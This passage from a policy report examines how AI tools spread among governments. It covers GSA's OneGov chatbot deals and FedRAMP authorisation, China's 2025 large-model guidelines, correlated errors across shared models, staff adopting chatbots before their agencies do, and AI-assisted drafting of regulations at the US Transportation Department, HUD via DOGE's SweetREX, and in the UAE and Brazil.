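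GSA, among the first agencies to cut Anthropic off, announced a larger agreement with the company on 27 October, eight months after the ban. FedScoop's *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts* (2026) describes a 40 percent discount on Claude with no minimum purchase, and says the company's relations outside the Pentagon appear solid. Health and Human Services has since given Anthropic a contract without competition. Agencies returned quickly once the threat had gone, which suggests the order changed what they did but not what they thought of the product. The order may still influence their next choice, since managers who remember it have a reason not to build an important service on a single supplier's model.

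### When federal law meets state rules

OMB's memos and the President's directive bind only federal agencies. To change how states and cities use AI, the federal government has to pay them or override their laws. In December 2025 Trump signed an executive order that asked officials to draft a federal law overriding many state AI laws, but not those on how state governments buy and use AI. Under that plan, a state could still require its benefits agency to test a fraud model, even if the state could no longer regulate the company that made the model.

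The same order directed the Commerce Department to withhold some broadband funding from states with "onerous" AI laws, and the exception for states' own use of AI does not cover that part. A state could in principle lose money over a strict rule for its own agencies, but the laws that have angered the administration mostly concern private companies.

A state can set AI rules for its cities and stop them from passing their own. A Texas law that took effect in January 2026 requires state and local agencies to tell people when they are dealing with an AI system, and it voids city ordinances on the use of AI. Every Texas city therefore has the same minimum rule, but cities can't pass stricter ordinances that others might have learned from.

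### China's guidelines on large models

In October 2025, eight months after the rush to adopt DeepSeek, the Cyberspace Administration of China (the internet regulator) and the country's economic planning agency published *Guidelines for the Deployment and Application of Artificial Intelligence Large Models* (2025). The guidelines encouraged departments to use large models for 13 kinds of work, from drafting documents to supporting law enforcement. They also warned against "digital formalism", meaning blindly chasing technological leadership, building systems without prior review and forcing staff to use them. These warnings apply to several of the DeepSeek launches of early 2025.

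The guidelines also allow provinces to run models centrally and supply them to the governments below. Cities deploy models under their province's unified requirements. Counties and lower levels should "in principle" use the computing power and models of the government above them and not build their own. The guidelines describe this as establishing a system in one jurisdiction and reusing it in many. Longgang, the Shenzhen district that deployed R1 eight days before the city did, ranks at county level, so under these guidelines it would normally have waited for Shenzhen.

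Agencies save a lot of testing when they reuse the same model. Suppose a province has 100 counties, and each would spend 20 working days testing its own model, or 2,000 days in all. If the counties shared one model, the province could test it for 200 days, ten times as long as each county would have and a tenth of the total time. The province is also more likely than a rural county to employ someone who knows how to run the test.

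A single provincial test may be better than each county's own, but any fault it misses reaches every county. Suppose 100 counties each test a tool separately, with a 10 percent chance of missing a serious fault. On average, 10 counties would run a faulty system, and at least one almost certainly would. If the province's test misses a fault only 4 percent of the time, the average falls to 4 counties, but there is a 96 percent chance that no county has the fault and a 4 percent chance that all 100 have it at once.

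The shared fault may also be harder to notice. A firm that gets a permit in one county and a refusal in the next has a clue that something is wrong, but when both counties use the same system, the same wrong refusal from both looks like policy. The province can, however, correct the fault everywhere with one update. The extra risk is also smaller than the example suggests, because counties choosing for themselves might all have picked DeepSeek anyway.

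A provincial test can't cover everything a county does with the model, such as answering questions using its own land records. The guidelines partly address this by requiring departments that serve the public to check what the model produces. They suggest manual review, automated controls or comparing the answers of several models. A county with only the model its province supplies would find it difficult to compare answers.

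It is uncertain how binding the guidelines are. They are presented as a basic reference, and their use of "in principle" leaves room for exceptions. They name no preferred model or supplier, so provinces can still differ and compete to look the most advanced.

### Pressure from above and from peers

Statistical evidence on AI tools is lacking, but researchers have compared the two kinds of pressure for other Chinese policies. In *Urban sustainability transitions in China*, Qian and Lyu (2026) used event history analysis to study how 263 cities adopted the "sponge city" policy between 2015 and 2020. A sponge city absorbs and stores rainwater to reduce flooding. The central government launched the policy in a group of pilot cities in 2015, and it spread mainly from those cities to others and from provincial capitals to ordinary cities.

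A one-unit increase in pressure from the central government multiplied a city's odds of adopting by 7.768, compared with 4.697 for pressure from the province and 3.074 for pressure from other cities. For a city with a 10 percent chance of adopting in a given year, these increases would raise the chance to about 46, 34 and 25 percent. The odds were also 1.74 times higher in a mayor's third year in office than in the first, which fits the idea that officials adopt policies with promotion in mind. The researchers found no such pattern for the cities' Communist Party secretaries.

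By these figures, pressure from the central government and pressure from other cities both matter, and central pressure matters more. That ranking is less certain than the decimals suggest, because a unit of one may not be comparable to a unit of the other. The two are also hard to separate in principle, because a city that sees its neighbours adopting may conclude that Beijing wants it to do the same.

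The result may not apply to AI tools. Sponge cities are expensive and bring little direct economic return, so officials had reason to hold back until a superior pushed them. DeepSeek's model was free to download and promised savings and publicity, so officials needed less pushing to adopt it. Storms and floods also forced some cities to act, whereas no comparable emergency has forced cities to adopt chatbots.

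Cities followed the sponge city policy over several years after the central government set it out, whereas governments rushed to adopt DeepSeek before the guidelines came out. Pressure from above may therefore matter less for whether Chinese governments use AI than for whose system they use. Researchers could check this by counting how many counties launched their own models before and after October 2025, and how many of those have since moved to their province's model.

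## How shared contracts and suppliers carry AI tools between agencies

Agencies that buy from the same contract can end up with the same AI tool without learning from, emulating or competing with each other, and without being ordered to adopt it. Shared buying therefore doesn't fit neatly into any of the four causes of diffusion. When a supplier offers every agency the same discount on the same day, the offer is a common shock, and the agencies that accept it may have no influence on each other. But one agency's contract or security review can also make the next agency's purchase easier, and then the earlier choice does affect the later one. US federal agencies have bought chatbots in both ways since 2025.

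### From the first buyer to the fiftieth

ChatGPT Enterprise, OpenAI's chatbot for organisations, went through most of the steps in little more than a year. On 5 August 2025, GSA (2025) announced that it had added ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini to its Multiple Award Schedule. The schedule is a catalogue of products whose suppliers have already agreed prices and terms with GSA, so agencies can order them without negotiating their own contracts. A day later, GSA (2025) offered ChatGPT Enterprise for $1 per agency.

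This was a government-wide price agreement, one of many in a GSA programme called OneGov. GSA settles the price and the standard terms. According to GSA's *OneGov IT*, each agency must still get quotes, document that sellers had a fair opportunity and follow its own approval rules. None of these purchasing steps requires anyone to check whether the chatbot gives correct answers about disability benefits.

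Before a federal agency runs a system, one of its senior officials has to accept the security risks in writing, a decision known as an authority to operate. The Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP) spares agencies much of this work by reviewing a cloud service once for all of them. Under a 2022 law, agencies must presume that its assessment is good enough for their own decision. GSA's buyers' guide *Buy SI* (for "super intelligence") advises agencies to reuse another agency's authority to operate "to maximize savings". FedRAMP's review covers how well a service protects data and keeps running, but not whether its answers are right.

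Until recently, a supplier needed one agency to sponsor its FedRAMP application, so at least one agency had a reason to look closely at the service before others reused the result. FedRAMP planned to drop that requirement for AI services, according to GSA's *AI in Action* (2025). It had also begun to fast-track chatbots for "routine and repeated use by federal workers" (GSA, 2025). FedRAMP listed ChatGPT Enterprise as the first. It had the required enterprise features, kept customers' data separate and was on GSA's schedule, and more than five of the two dozen largest agencies had shown demand for it.

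Using demand as a criterion makes sense because reviewers have limited time and should spend it on services that agencies want. But popularity then speeds up authorisation, which makes a tool easier to buy and therefore more popular. Without a sponsor, no agency has to assess a service for its own purposes before others reuse the authorisation, so later buyers may wrongly assume that an earlier one examined it carefully.

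Agencies could buy ChatGPT for $1 about five months before they had a shared security authorisation to reuse, though each could authorise it alone. OpenAI planned to complete its authorisation at the Low level, the least demanding, by early November 2025, but at the end of December GSA still expected the first three fast-tracked authorisations in January. AI companies had also avoided the wait by offering their models through Microsoft's and Amazon's cloud platforms, as FedScoop reported earlier in 2025. OpenAI (2026) announced in April that it had reached the Moderate level.

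Cooperative purchasing takes AI tools beyond the federal government. One government runs the competition and signs the contract, and others buy under it. US states have long done this through NASPO ValuePoint, where a lead state runs the competition and other states sign a short addendum. GSA's agreement with OpenAI, which took effect in October 2026, is open to state, local and tribal governments, so a town of 5,000 people can now buy ChatGPT at a price GSA negotiated for the federal government. Federal agencies can also authorise their contractors to order through OneGov, so a tool may reach an agency as part of a contractor's project.

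| Step | Who checked what | What the check covers | What the next buyer may assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price agreement | GSA checked the price and contract terms | Any order for the product | The tool is worth buying for its own work |
| Security authorisation | FedRAMP checked the protection of data | Data up to a stated level of risk | The tool is safe in every sense |
| Another agency's trial | Its staff reported whether the tool helped them | Their tasks, with that year's version | The tool will help with other tasks too |
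| Cooperative purchase | The lead government checked that the competition was fair | The needs it wrote into the contract | Somebody tested the tool for places like this one |

An agency that buys an AI tool after many others have may find a good price, a security authorisation and satisfied earlier customers, but no test of the tool on its own work. GSA advises agencies to start with a small group of users and measure the results. But *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (Bracken, 2026) reports that Ryan Palmer, GSA's architecture lead for AI, has argued AI advances so fast that lengthy trials can become pointless. Palmer was promoting USAi, GSA's shared platform, which offers several companies' models. He said GSA does the buying and testing so that agency teams can "rapidly turn the key".

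Trial results go out of date, but a useful test can be short. If a permit office gives the chatbot 100 past questions with known answers and it gets them all right, the office can be about 95 percent confident that the error rate on similar questions is below 3 percent. The rule of thumb for this limit, when there are no errors, is three divided by the number of questions. One employee could run the test in a couple of days and repeat it after each major update. GSA can't run the test for the office because it doesn't have the questions.

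### Prices since 2025

GSA made similar deals with the other leading American AI companies, and by late 2026 they had gone in two directions.

| Product | First OneGov price | Terms in November 2026 | Who can buy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (OpenAI) | $1 per agency | 50% off usage until December 2028 | Federal, state, local, tribal |
| Claude (Anthropic) | $1 | 40% off usage until January 2029 | Federal, state, local, tribal |
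| Gemini (Google) | $0.47 per agency | Same price until February 2027 | Federal only |
| Grok (xAI) | $0.42 per agency | Same price until March 2027 | Federal only |
| Perplexity | $0.25 per agency | Same price until March 2027 | Federal only |

*Google again extends GSA OneGov deal for Gemini* (Will, 2026) reports that the November extension was Google's second. Microsoft also offered agencies a free first year of Copilot.

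In May 2026 a GSA official said that agencies had placed more than 120 orders for OneGov's AI products, which gave about 3.4 million people access to them. The number who use the tools may be much lower. GSA puts the savings from the AI agreements at about $1.4 billion, but if it calculates them against list prices, that figure includes money many agencies would never have spent.

Jessica Tillipman, who teaches procurement law at George Washington University, thinks the cheap first year weakens the government's bargaining position. FedScoop's *OneGov AI deals are ending* (2026) reports her argument that staff build their work around a tool during the promotion, so switching at renewal would also disrupt that work. She calls this behavioural lock-in because staff habits, rather than the software itself, may tie an agency to the product. GSA replies that OneGov only standardises prices and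 terms, and that agencies remain free to choose.

The renewals fit parts of both accounts. OpenAI and Anthropic gave large discounts with no minimum purchase, better terms than a captive customer would expect. But the price rose steeply for anyone who relied on the tools. Suppose 1,000 employees each use $20 worth of ChatGPT a month at list price. After paying $1 for the first year, their agency would pay $120,000 for the next, even at half price. The bill is also hard to forecast, because the companies charge by the amount of text processed and, as FedScoop reports, a few heavy users can account for much of the total.

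Federal agencies dropped Claude within days when the President ordered them to, so leaving a chatbot is technically easy. Several went back within months, perhaps because they had missed it or just because it was a good product at a good price.

### What the inventories reveal about suppliers

Contractors have helped build 72 percent of the AI uses that US agencies have fully deployed, according to Brookings. But that figure covers only uses whose entries list a developer, and most entries for 2025 don't. Of the roughly 1,600 that do, including those still in testing, contractors worked on about 63 percent. Among projects not yet deployed, the split between contractors and agency staff was about even. Either agencies have recently started to build more for themselves, or they can build prototypes but struggle to put them into use without a supplier. If the second explanation is right, the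 tools that reach other agencies will mostly come from companies.

The 72 percent measures reliance on outside firms, not how concentrated that reliance is. If fifty agencies each hired a different contractor, all their tools would involve contractors but no two agencies would share a supplier. Measuring concentration requires counting products. Of 3,611 uses in the 2025 inventory, 102 ran on some version of Microsoft's Copilot and 25 mentioned Claude, according to Government Executive's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025*. Copilot's share is therefore less than 3 percent, which seems small for a product that comes with the office software most agencies already run.

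The count is low partly because agencies don't have to list most of what Copilot does. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* lets agencies report 20 common uses of AI in bulk, including writing first drafts, summarising long reports, transcribing meetings or interviews, sorting incoming email and writing code. An agency certifies on a form that it uses AI in these ways and publishes a list of the uses that apply. A department where 50,000 people draft letters in Copilot can report this as one item, as can a commission where three people do.

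The rule is reasonable. OMB calls it "impracticable" to list every use of AI in ordinary commercial software, and an inventory with an entry for each office that summarises its meetings would be useless to readers. An individual entry has fields for the supplier's name, the start date, the authority to operate and the data involved, and researchers testing for diffusion could use the start dates to order adoptions within a year. But bulk certification requires none of these details, so the inventory is least informative about drafting tools, which are spreading fastest through shared contracts.

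Agencies must still list a high-impact use separately, even if all their staff have the software. For high-impact uses already in operation, they must also report on testing, independent review, monitoring and appeals. A later buyer could in principle look up whether the first agency tested the tool for the same purpose, although Brookings found that many of these entries are incomplete.

The exception depends on someone noticing when a common use becomes consequential. Suppose an agency certifies in December that it uses AI to transcribe and summarise interviews. In March its caseworkers start deciding asylum or disability claims from the summaries without returning to the transcripts. The use has arguably become high-impact, but the agency has installed nothing new and signed no new contract, so no step in the purchasing process would alert anyone. OMB tells agencies to lean towards listing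 a use when they are unsure, but this helps only if someone asks whether the use should be listed.

### Good terms and bad ones

Shared buying is most useful to agencies that could not do the work themselves. The 11 small US agencies in the 2025 inventory, each with fewer than 1,000 staff, reported only 60 AI uses between them. An agency that small probably has nobody who could negotiate changes to OpenAI's standard terms, and would probably have little chance of success if it did. Langevin points out that some of the agencies with the fewest resources also run the tools that matter most to people on low incomes.

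In late September 2026 GSA issued a standard clause for AI contracts, which became mandatory in new contracts on 19 October. Will (2026), in *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause*, describes how it protects government data. This includes information about how the government uses a tool, if it would reveal how an agency operates, even when no single record would. Suppliers must also make "reasonable efforts" to put accuracy first and to acknowledge uncertainty. The Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, considered the clause much better than earlier drafts. GSA's new agreement with OpenAI incorporates GSA's AI terms, so a small agency gets them without needing its own lawyer. Local governments can also borrow contract language from each other, for example through the GovAI Coalition's templates.

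Shared contracts spread badly written terms as easily as good ones. GSA's clause reserves the government's right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content", and Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, said she didn't know exactly what that meant. She fears officials could use it to exclude suppliers whose answers they dislike. If agencies each wrote their own contracts, some would leave such wording out and others could compare the results. But when one body writes the clause, critics need to change only one text. GSA removed most of an earlier requirement on "unbiased AI principles" after two rounds of public comment.

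### When many agencies make the same mistake

Sharing a tool can also concentrate errors on fewer people. Suppose 8,000 people each apply for housing aid, food aid and cash benefits, and the tool at each of the three offices wrongly rejects 5 percent of them, for a total of 1,200 wrong rejections. If the offices use different tools whose errors are independent, about 1,140 people are wrongly rejected at least once, but only one person is likely to be rejected by all three. If the offices share a tool that makes the same mistakes each time, 400 people lose all three benefits and nobody else is wrongly rejected.

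In *Picking on the Same Person*, Bommasani and colleagues (2022) tested whether AI systems that share components reject the same people, a pattern they call outcome homogenisation. Systems trained on the same data did reject the same people more often. When systems shared only an underlying model that developers then adapted to separate tasks, the results were mixed and depended on how the developers had adapted it. Two agencies using ChatGPT may therefore make quite different mistakes if one gives it detailed instructions and the other gives it none. They are more likely to make the same mistakes if both keep the supplier's standard settings.

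*Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) presents a mathematical model of firms choosing among the same job applicants. In the model, firms can make worse hires overall when they all use one algorithm, even if it is more accurate than each firm's own judgement, because firms that judge independently can catch good applicants whom others missed. This applies only partly to government, since benefits offices don't compete for claimants. It applies better to agencies that hire from the same pool or choose among the same applicants for research grants.

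Using several suppliers, as GSA's menu of five chatbots seems to allow, may not fully protect agencies from shared errors, because different companies' models often fail on the same questions. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 language models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time. On questions with four options, two models guessing at random among the wrong answers would agree a third of the time. The larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them. Today's models make fewer mistakes than those in the study, but the errors that remain may well be the ones they share.

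This matters when an agency uses one model to check another. Suppose each gets 5 percent of yes-or-no decisions wrong. The chance that both are wrong on the same case is

p² + r × p × (1 − p)

where p is the error rate and r is the correlation between their errors, from 0 (independent) to 1 (identical). With independent errors, both fail in 0.25 percent of cases, or one in 400. With a correlation of 0.5, both fail in about 2.6 percent, or one in 38. The second model still catches nearly half of the first one's errors, which is worth having, but an agency that assumed independence would expect it to catch 95 percent.

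Agencies that get a tool from a shared source can also all lose it at once, as happened when GSA suspended Claude on USAi. Having a choice of suppliers helps here, because an office can switch to Gemini while Claude is unavailable, even if the two make similar mistakes.

Common tools could also make errors easier to find if agencies pooled what they noticed. An office that gets a wrong answer about a pension rule may think it was bad luck unless it learns that thirty offices got the same answer. Palmer says GSA is working on standard ways to record how agencies use USAi, which might help detect such patterns. But these records won't contain the correct answers, so agencies would have to check samples of their own cases by hand and send the errors to somebody who compares them.

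## How staff spread drafting tools before their agencies adopt them

A drafting tool can enter an agency without an order, a contract or a decision by managers. An employee with a web browser can open ChatGPT, paste in a letter and ask for a clearer version. The agency is then using AI, though nobody has requested a budget, reviewed the tool's security or listed it in an inventory. Decision tools can't spread this way because a caseworker can't connect a fraud model to the claims database on their own.

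Private use by staff is closer to a common shock that reaches every agency at once than to policy diffusion, since no government has made a choice that others could follow. But it can largely determine what an agency chooses later, when managers have to decide about a tool that half their staff already use.

### How many public workers had already started

In March 2025, Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues (2026, *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?*) asked 3,362 public sector workers in ten countries whether they had used AI in their jobs and whether their organisation had adopted it. Of those surveyed, 68 percent had used generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images.

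| Region | Respondents | Had used generative AI at work | Said their organisation had adopted AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | 845 | 84% | just over 50% |
| United States | 950 | 70% | 32% |
| Seven EU countries | 568 | 65% | 19% |
| United Kingdom | 999 | 55% | 36% |

In the UK, use had risen from 22 percent in the team's 2023 survey. British organisations were almost twice as likely as EU ones to have adopted AI, yet British staff were less likely to use it. That is hard to explain if staff start using AI only when their employer does. However, the EU respondents were younger and more of them worked in education, and younger people and education workers both use AI more.

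The last two columns measure slightly different things. Anyone who had ever tried a chatbot at work counts as a user, while the adoption figure depends on what respondents knew about their employer's plans. But between 65 and 80 percent of generative AI users in each region used it daily or weekly, so most were regular users. The gap between use and adoption also remains when education workers are excluded. They made up 41 percent of the EU sample, and 86 percent of them used some form of AI. Among the other EU respondents, about two thirds used AI, and about 17 percent reported that their organisation had adopted it.

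The percentages are probably too high. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys, and its members are likely to be comfortable with new software. The questionnaire was in English everywhere, which shut out many Polish or German officials, and the researchers did not weight the answers to match each country's workforce. France contributed only 59 people. The gap between staff and employers is more reliable, because even if the true EU figure were half of 65 percent, it would still be well above 19 percent.

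Respondents mostly used the tools for office work. More than 70 percent of users wrote emails with them, and more than half used them to read, review or edit documents. Respondents in every profession used them least for work done directly with the public. ChatGPT was the most popular tool, followed by Copilot and Gemini.

These answers predate the main official offers. DWP gave all its staff the free version of Copilot a month after the survey, and GSA's $1 chatbots followed in August 2025. When these offers came, a large share of staff in both governments had probably already started using AI.

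### From private use to an official licence

Managers often have little reason to object to private use, because many of them do it too. In the survey, 77 percent of supervisors had used generative AI, compared with 62 percent of other staff. In every region, a sizeable share of respondents said their organisation was increasingly optimistic about AI but had no plan to adopt it. At this stage, managers tolerate private use and people talk about it openly, but nobody has decided what it is for.

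Written rules may not reach the people using the tools. The British government published a framework for generative AI in January 2024, and 14 months later only 8 percent of the UK respondents had heard of it. The true share may be even lower, since 9 percent of the American respondents also said they knew the British framework. Frontline staff used generative AI slightly more than office staff but knew less about the guidelines.

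*The Main Barrier to AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Gomes, 2026) describes a team in the health department of Brazil's Federal District that processed disciplinary cases and whose members mostly had no legal training. Free chatbots were available, but the team wasn't using them to speed up its work. Gomes, an official who managed two government units, therefore built a 20-hour course on how to write instructions for a chatbot, what confidential data to keep out of it and when a person must review the result. The team's average processing time fell by 18 percent in 2024, and a second unit's fell by 50 percent in 2025.

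These results are weak evidence that AI caused the improvement, because Gomes designed the method, taught the course and managed both units, and there was no comparison group. The case is more informative about how the practice spread. The agencies had no budget for paid software, so staff used the free versions. The district's school of government then put the course in its catalogue, open to employees of every department, so the practice could spread to other agencies. Gomes also points out that managers can use results from free tools to justify buying the paid versions later. His account qualifies the idea that a browser is enough, because this team had browsers and still needed someone to show them what to do.

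Managers may buy a licence even if they doubt that the tool helps. Suppose 550 of an agency's 1,000 employees use private chatbot accounts, and each month 2 percent of them paste in a resident's personal details. That makes 11 disclosures a month to a company with which the agency has no contract. Blocking the website would push some of this use onto personal phones, where the agency can't see it. A licence would keep the details under terms the agency has agreed to. Managers are then choosing between controlled and uncontrolled use, so another agency's disappointing trial has little effect on their decision.

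An agency that buys a licence for this reason is approving what its staff were already doing, so the order in which agencies sign contracts is even weaker evidence that they influence one another. The licence settles who holds the data, but not whether the habits staff formed on their own are good.

North Carolina's transport department, by contrast, required training first. In 2025 it gave Copilot to about 175 of its roughly 11,000 employees for eight weeks, after they had completed a short course. It told them not to send AI-written text outside the department without human review, or to base engineering or legal decisions on it without checking it. Shoghli, Banani Ardecani and Mohamadi Hezaveh (2026), in *Persona Migration and Expectation Recalibration in Generative AI Adoption*, surveyed the employees before and after the eight weeks and matched usable answers from 124 of them.

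Before the transport department's pilot, about half of the participants had little or no experience of ChatGPT, even outside work. This is a reason for caution about the online survey, in which 70 percent of Americans had used generative AI on the job, although a transport department isn't typical of the public sector either. After eight weeks, ratings of Copilot's usefulness had fallen from 3.85 to 3.62 out of 5, while the intention to keep using it had risen from 3.80 to 3.88, a difference that could be chance. Employees found the tool less useful than they had hoped but still planned to keep using it, so disappointment alone seems unlikely to reverse adoption.

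Shoghli and colleagues also sorted employees into groups by their initial attitude. Of the 19 most enthusiastic, 68 percent had moved to a less enthusiastic group by the end, while 40 percent of the 35 sceptics had become more positive. Some of this movement would have happened without the pilot, because people who give extreme answers once tend to give more moderate ones next time.

Official training can eventually make AI use part of the job. *Keeping a human in the AI loop is 'untenable' due to cuts* (Will, 2026) reports that new diplomats at the US State Department now learn which AI tools to use and how not to use them. A department official estimated that its chatbot, StateChat, saves people about two hours a week.

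### From emails to regulations and laws

An agency that has a chatbot for emails can also use it to draft regulations without buying anything else. In the US government, however, the push to use AI this way has come mainly from political appointees, and some of the staff who write rules have resisted. The table compares four efforts to use AI in making rules or laws.

| Government body | What is in use | What is planned or uncertain | Who checks the text |
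|---|---|---|---|
| US Department of Transportation | Gemini drafted one aviation rule, unpublished as of January 2026 | Drafting rules with AI across the department | Department staff, then a White House office |
| US Department of Housing and Urban Development | AI reviewed 1,083 sections of its rules | Whether any repeal resulted | Programme staff and attorneys |
| United Arab Emirates | A cabinet office to lead the work | AI that drafts laws and suggests updates | Officials, as final arbiters |
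| Brazil's Chamber of Deputies | Ulysses, which sorts deputies' requests and finds similar bills | | Staff consultants, then deputies |

The news organisation ProPublica revealed the Department of Transportation's plan in January 2026, using meeting notes and interviews with six employees. At a demonstration in December 2025, a presenter told more than 100 staff that Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work of writing regulations. The presenter typed in a topic the audience had suggested, and Gemini produced something resembling a proposed rule. One employee said the draft lacked the text that would go into the code of regulations, the part with legal force.

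Gregory Zerzan, the department's general counsel, wanted a complete draft to reach the White House office that reviews regulations within 30 days of the first idea. "We don't even need a very good rule on XYZ," he told colleagues. "We want good enough." The department writes rules on aircraft, gas pipelines and freight trains, and some staff feared that errors would kill people. Later versions of Gemini will write better drafts, so complaints about its mistakes may soon be out of date. The shortage of people to check the drafts is a more lasting problem. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 attorneys.

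Zerzan also called the department the "first agency that is fully enabled to use AI to draft rules". Four senior technology officials in the administration told ProPublica that they knew of no wider plan, and one attributed the claim to agencies wanting to look like leaders in AI. Chinese districts made similar claims about DeepSeek in 2025. If other departments follow, they may be imitating an announcement, since nobody outside the department has yet been able to read the one rule it is known to have drafted with AI.

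In the summer of 2025, the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting team that Elon Musk led, showed staff at the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) an AI tool called SweetREX. It recommended whether to keep, delete or partly delete each rule. FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* reports that the instructions treated proposed deletions as "the default case" and required staff who disagreed to note their reasons in a spreadsheet. The legal group Democracy Forward obtained the instructions under the Freedom of Information Act.

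An employee who agreed could move on, so the easiest response was to accept the deletion. The number of sections to check made this worse. AI had covered 1,083 sections of HUD's rules in under two weeks, according to TechSpot's *DOGE's AI tool misreads law*. If an attorney needs two hours to read a section and the statute behind it, checking them all would take 2,166 hours, more than a year's work for one person.

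Public comments on proposed rules raise the same problem. DOGE's presentation estimated that staff needed about 36 hours to review 100,000 comments and that SweetREX would cut this to 2.4 hours. Thirty-six hours is about 1.3 seconds per comment. Many comments are copies of the same letter, so nobody reads every one in full, but a former Labor Department official told FedScoop that such reviews often took weeks, even for rushed rules. DOGE exaggerated how fast people already worked, which made a cursory machine review look like a modest change.

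It is unclear how much agencies have used SweetREX. According to the campaign group Public Citizen, it was still in development in August 2025, and its designers also intended it to draft proposed and final rules, with human approval at each agency's discretion. *FAR from the APA*, by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem in Notice & Comment, cites reports that the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau used it to write all of its deregulations. FedScoop's sources could not tell whether HUD had repealed anything based on SweetREX's output.

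The United Arab Emirates announced the most ambitious plan on 14 April 2025. It created a Regulatory Intelligence Office to run a system that would track how laws affect society and suggest changes, according to Akin Gump's *UAE Set to Use AI to Write Laws* (2025). The government hoped to issue legislation up to 70 percent faster. Al Ahdal, a lawyer at a firm in Dubai, expects AI to write first drafts and flag conflicts with other laws, and people to make the final decisions. In January 2026 the government presented a white paper at Davos, which Pinsent Masons' *UAE explores AI-assisted law making and ‘dynamic’ regulatory regime* still described as a vision. The country's parliament is mainly advisory, so few people outside government could stop a poor draft.

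Since 2018, Brazil's Chamber of Deputies has used the AI system Ulysses to help route deputies' requests for bills to the right specialist and to find earlier bills on the same subject. A staff member then writes the text. This reduces the risk that a machine will invent a provision, but a search that misses an important earlier bill can still affect the draft.

### What the existing checks can see

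A US agency must normally publish a proposed rule, invite comments and answer the significant ones before the rule takes effect. Repealing a rule usually means writing a new one, and the whole process typically takes a year, according to Government Executive (2025). Because the text and the agency's reasons are public, commenters may well catch a false statistic or a misread statute, whether a person or an AI tool wrote it. But they can't see whether an employee weighed the alternatives or accepted a paragraph from Gemini.

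Some repeals may avoid even this check. According to the GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review*, a 2025 presidential memorandum argued that agencies could immediately repeal certain rules without public notice and comment. Guidance documents, which tell the public how an agency interprets its rules, generally don't need a comment period. Democracy Forward's *Using AI for Governance and Personnel Decisions* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs has released records confirming that it used AI to repeal some of its guidance.

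The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention also uses a generative AI tool to analyse public comments, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies*. *Don't Believe the Hype* (Skerry, 2026), a memo for Public Citizen, which opposes AI in rulemaking, describes a lawsuit over the Education Department's apparent use of AI to review and answer comments. Campaigners can also use AI to write comments. In the extreme case, AI would write both the objections and the replies, and the public record would still look complete.

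Courts already require agencies to disclose the main facts behind a rule and to explain the assumptions of any computer model they relied on. Ascher, in *Seeking Disclosure of AI Usage in Agency Rulemaking*, argues that these requirements could extend to AI but concedes that they may not cover every use. An agency would probably have to explain a machine learning model it used to set a pollution limit, but probably not its use of Gemini to tidy prose. Using AI to draft the legal reasoning falls somewhere in between. Ascher suggests that members of the public ask in their comments which product the agency used, what instructions staff gave it, what it produced and how they checked the output. The agency would probably have to give a reasoned answer if the comment made a legal case for disclosure.

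Judges are reluctant to probe officials' minds, so they look at the process an agency used to reach its decision. Goodwin and Salem object that an agency using a commercial model cannot show all of that process, because nobody there knows which factors influenced the model's output. They want agencies to negotiate for information about how suppliers trained their models, although the usual rules for buying commercial products make this difficult. But a list of training data would not help a judge much in understanding why a model recommended deleting a particular housing rule. The instructions staff typed and the answers they received would be much more useful.

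Harper, of the Freedom of the Press Foundation, reports that the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) refused to release more than 100 documents on its use of AI to find rules to change or eliminate. HUD argued that prompts and "deliberative AI input" fall under an exemption meant to protect candid discussion among officials. Agencies can choose to release records even where this exemption applies. If courts accept HUD's argument, the best evidence of how AI shaped a rule could stay secret, even though the rule itself is public.

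The use case inventories don't fill the gap. HUD's inventory has no entry for SweetREX, and OMB allows bulk reporting of AI used to write first drafts, so a department could plausibly treat a draft regulation like a draft email.

Legislatures reveal even less about authorship. In 2023 the city council of Porto Alegre, Brazil, unanimously passed an ordinance on stolen water meters. Its sponsor, Ramiro Rosário, disclosed only afterwards that ChatGPT had written it. The other councillors had been free to read the text and had found nothing wrong with it. Whether their review worked depends on whether it matters who or what wrote the ordinance.

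### Whether human drafters do any better

Defenders of AI drafting can fairly reply that people have never written rules as carefully as critics imply. US agencies copy from earlier rules, and Venezuela's legislators put their own country on a tax blacklist by copying. Agencies often hire contractors to read and summarise comments, and they largely settle a rule before inviting any, as another essay on Notice & Comment points out. Lobbyists supply bills to legislators, who don't have to disclose the source. *AI-Generated Law Isn't Necessarily a Terrible Idea*, on Schneier on Security, argues more broadly that the Emirates are joining other countries that already use AI to write legislation.

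This reply refutes the argument that a rule is bad because a machine wrote it. A good model may catch a contradiction between two statutes that a tired attorney would miss, and Gemini would probably have noticed Venezuela on the list if asked. But the reply doesn't justify less checking. Suppose a person makes one serious error in every 20 rules and drafts 10 rules a year, while an AI makes one in every 40 and drafts 100. The AI's error rate is half the person's, but the agency now has 2.5 serious errors a year to find instead of 0.5, with the same number of reviewers or fewer.

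Agencies may not have those reviewers. Rudolf Rojas, an IT official at the Department of Agriculture, said in October 2026 that keeping a human in the loop had become "untenable" because the department no longer had the resources, Will reports. He was talking about computer security, not regulations, and he wanted strict limits on what the AI could do alone. But a department that can't spare staff to supervise its networks may also struggle to find people to read a hundred draft rules.

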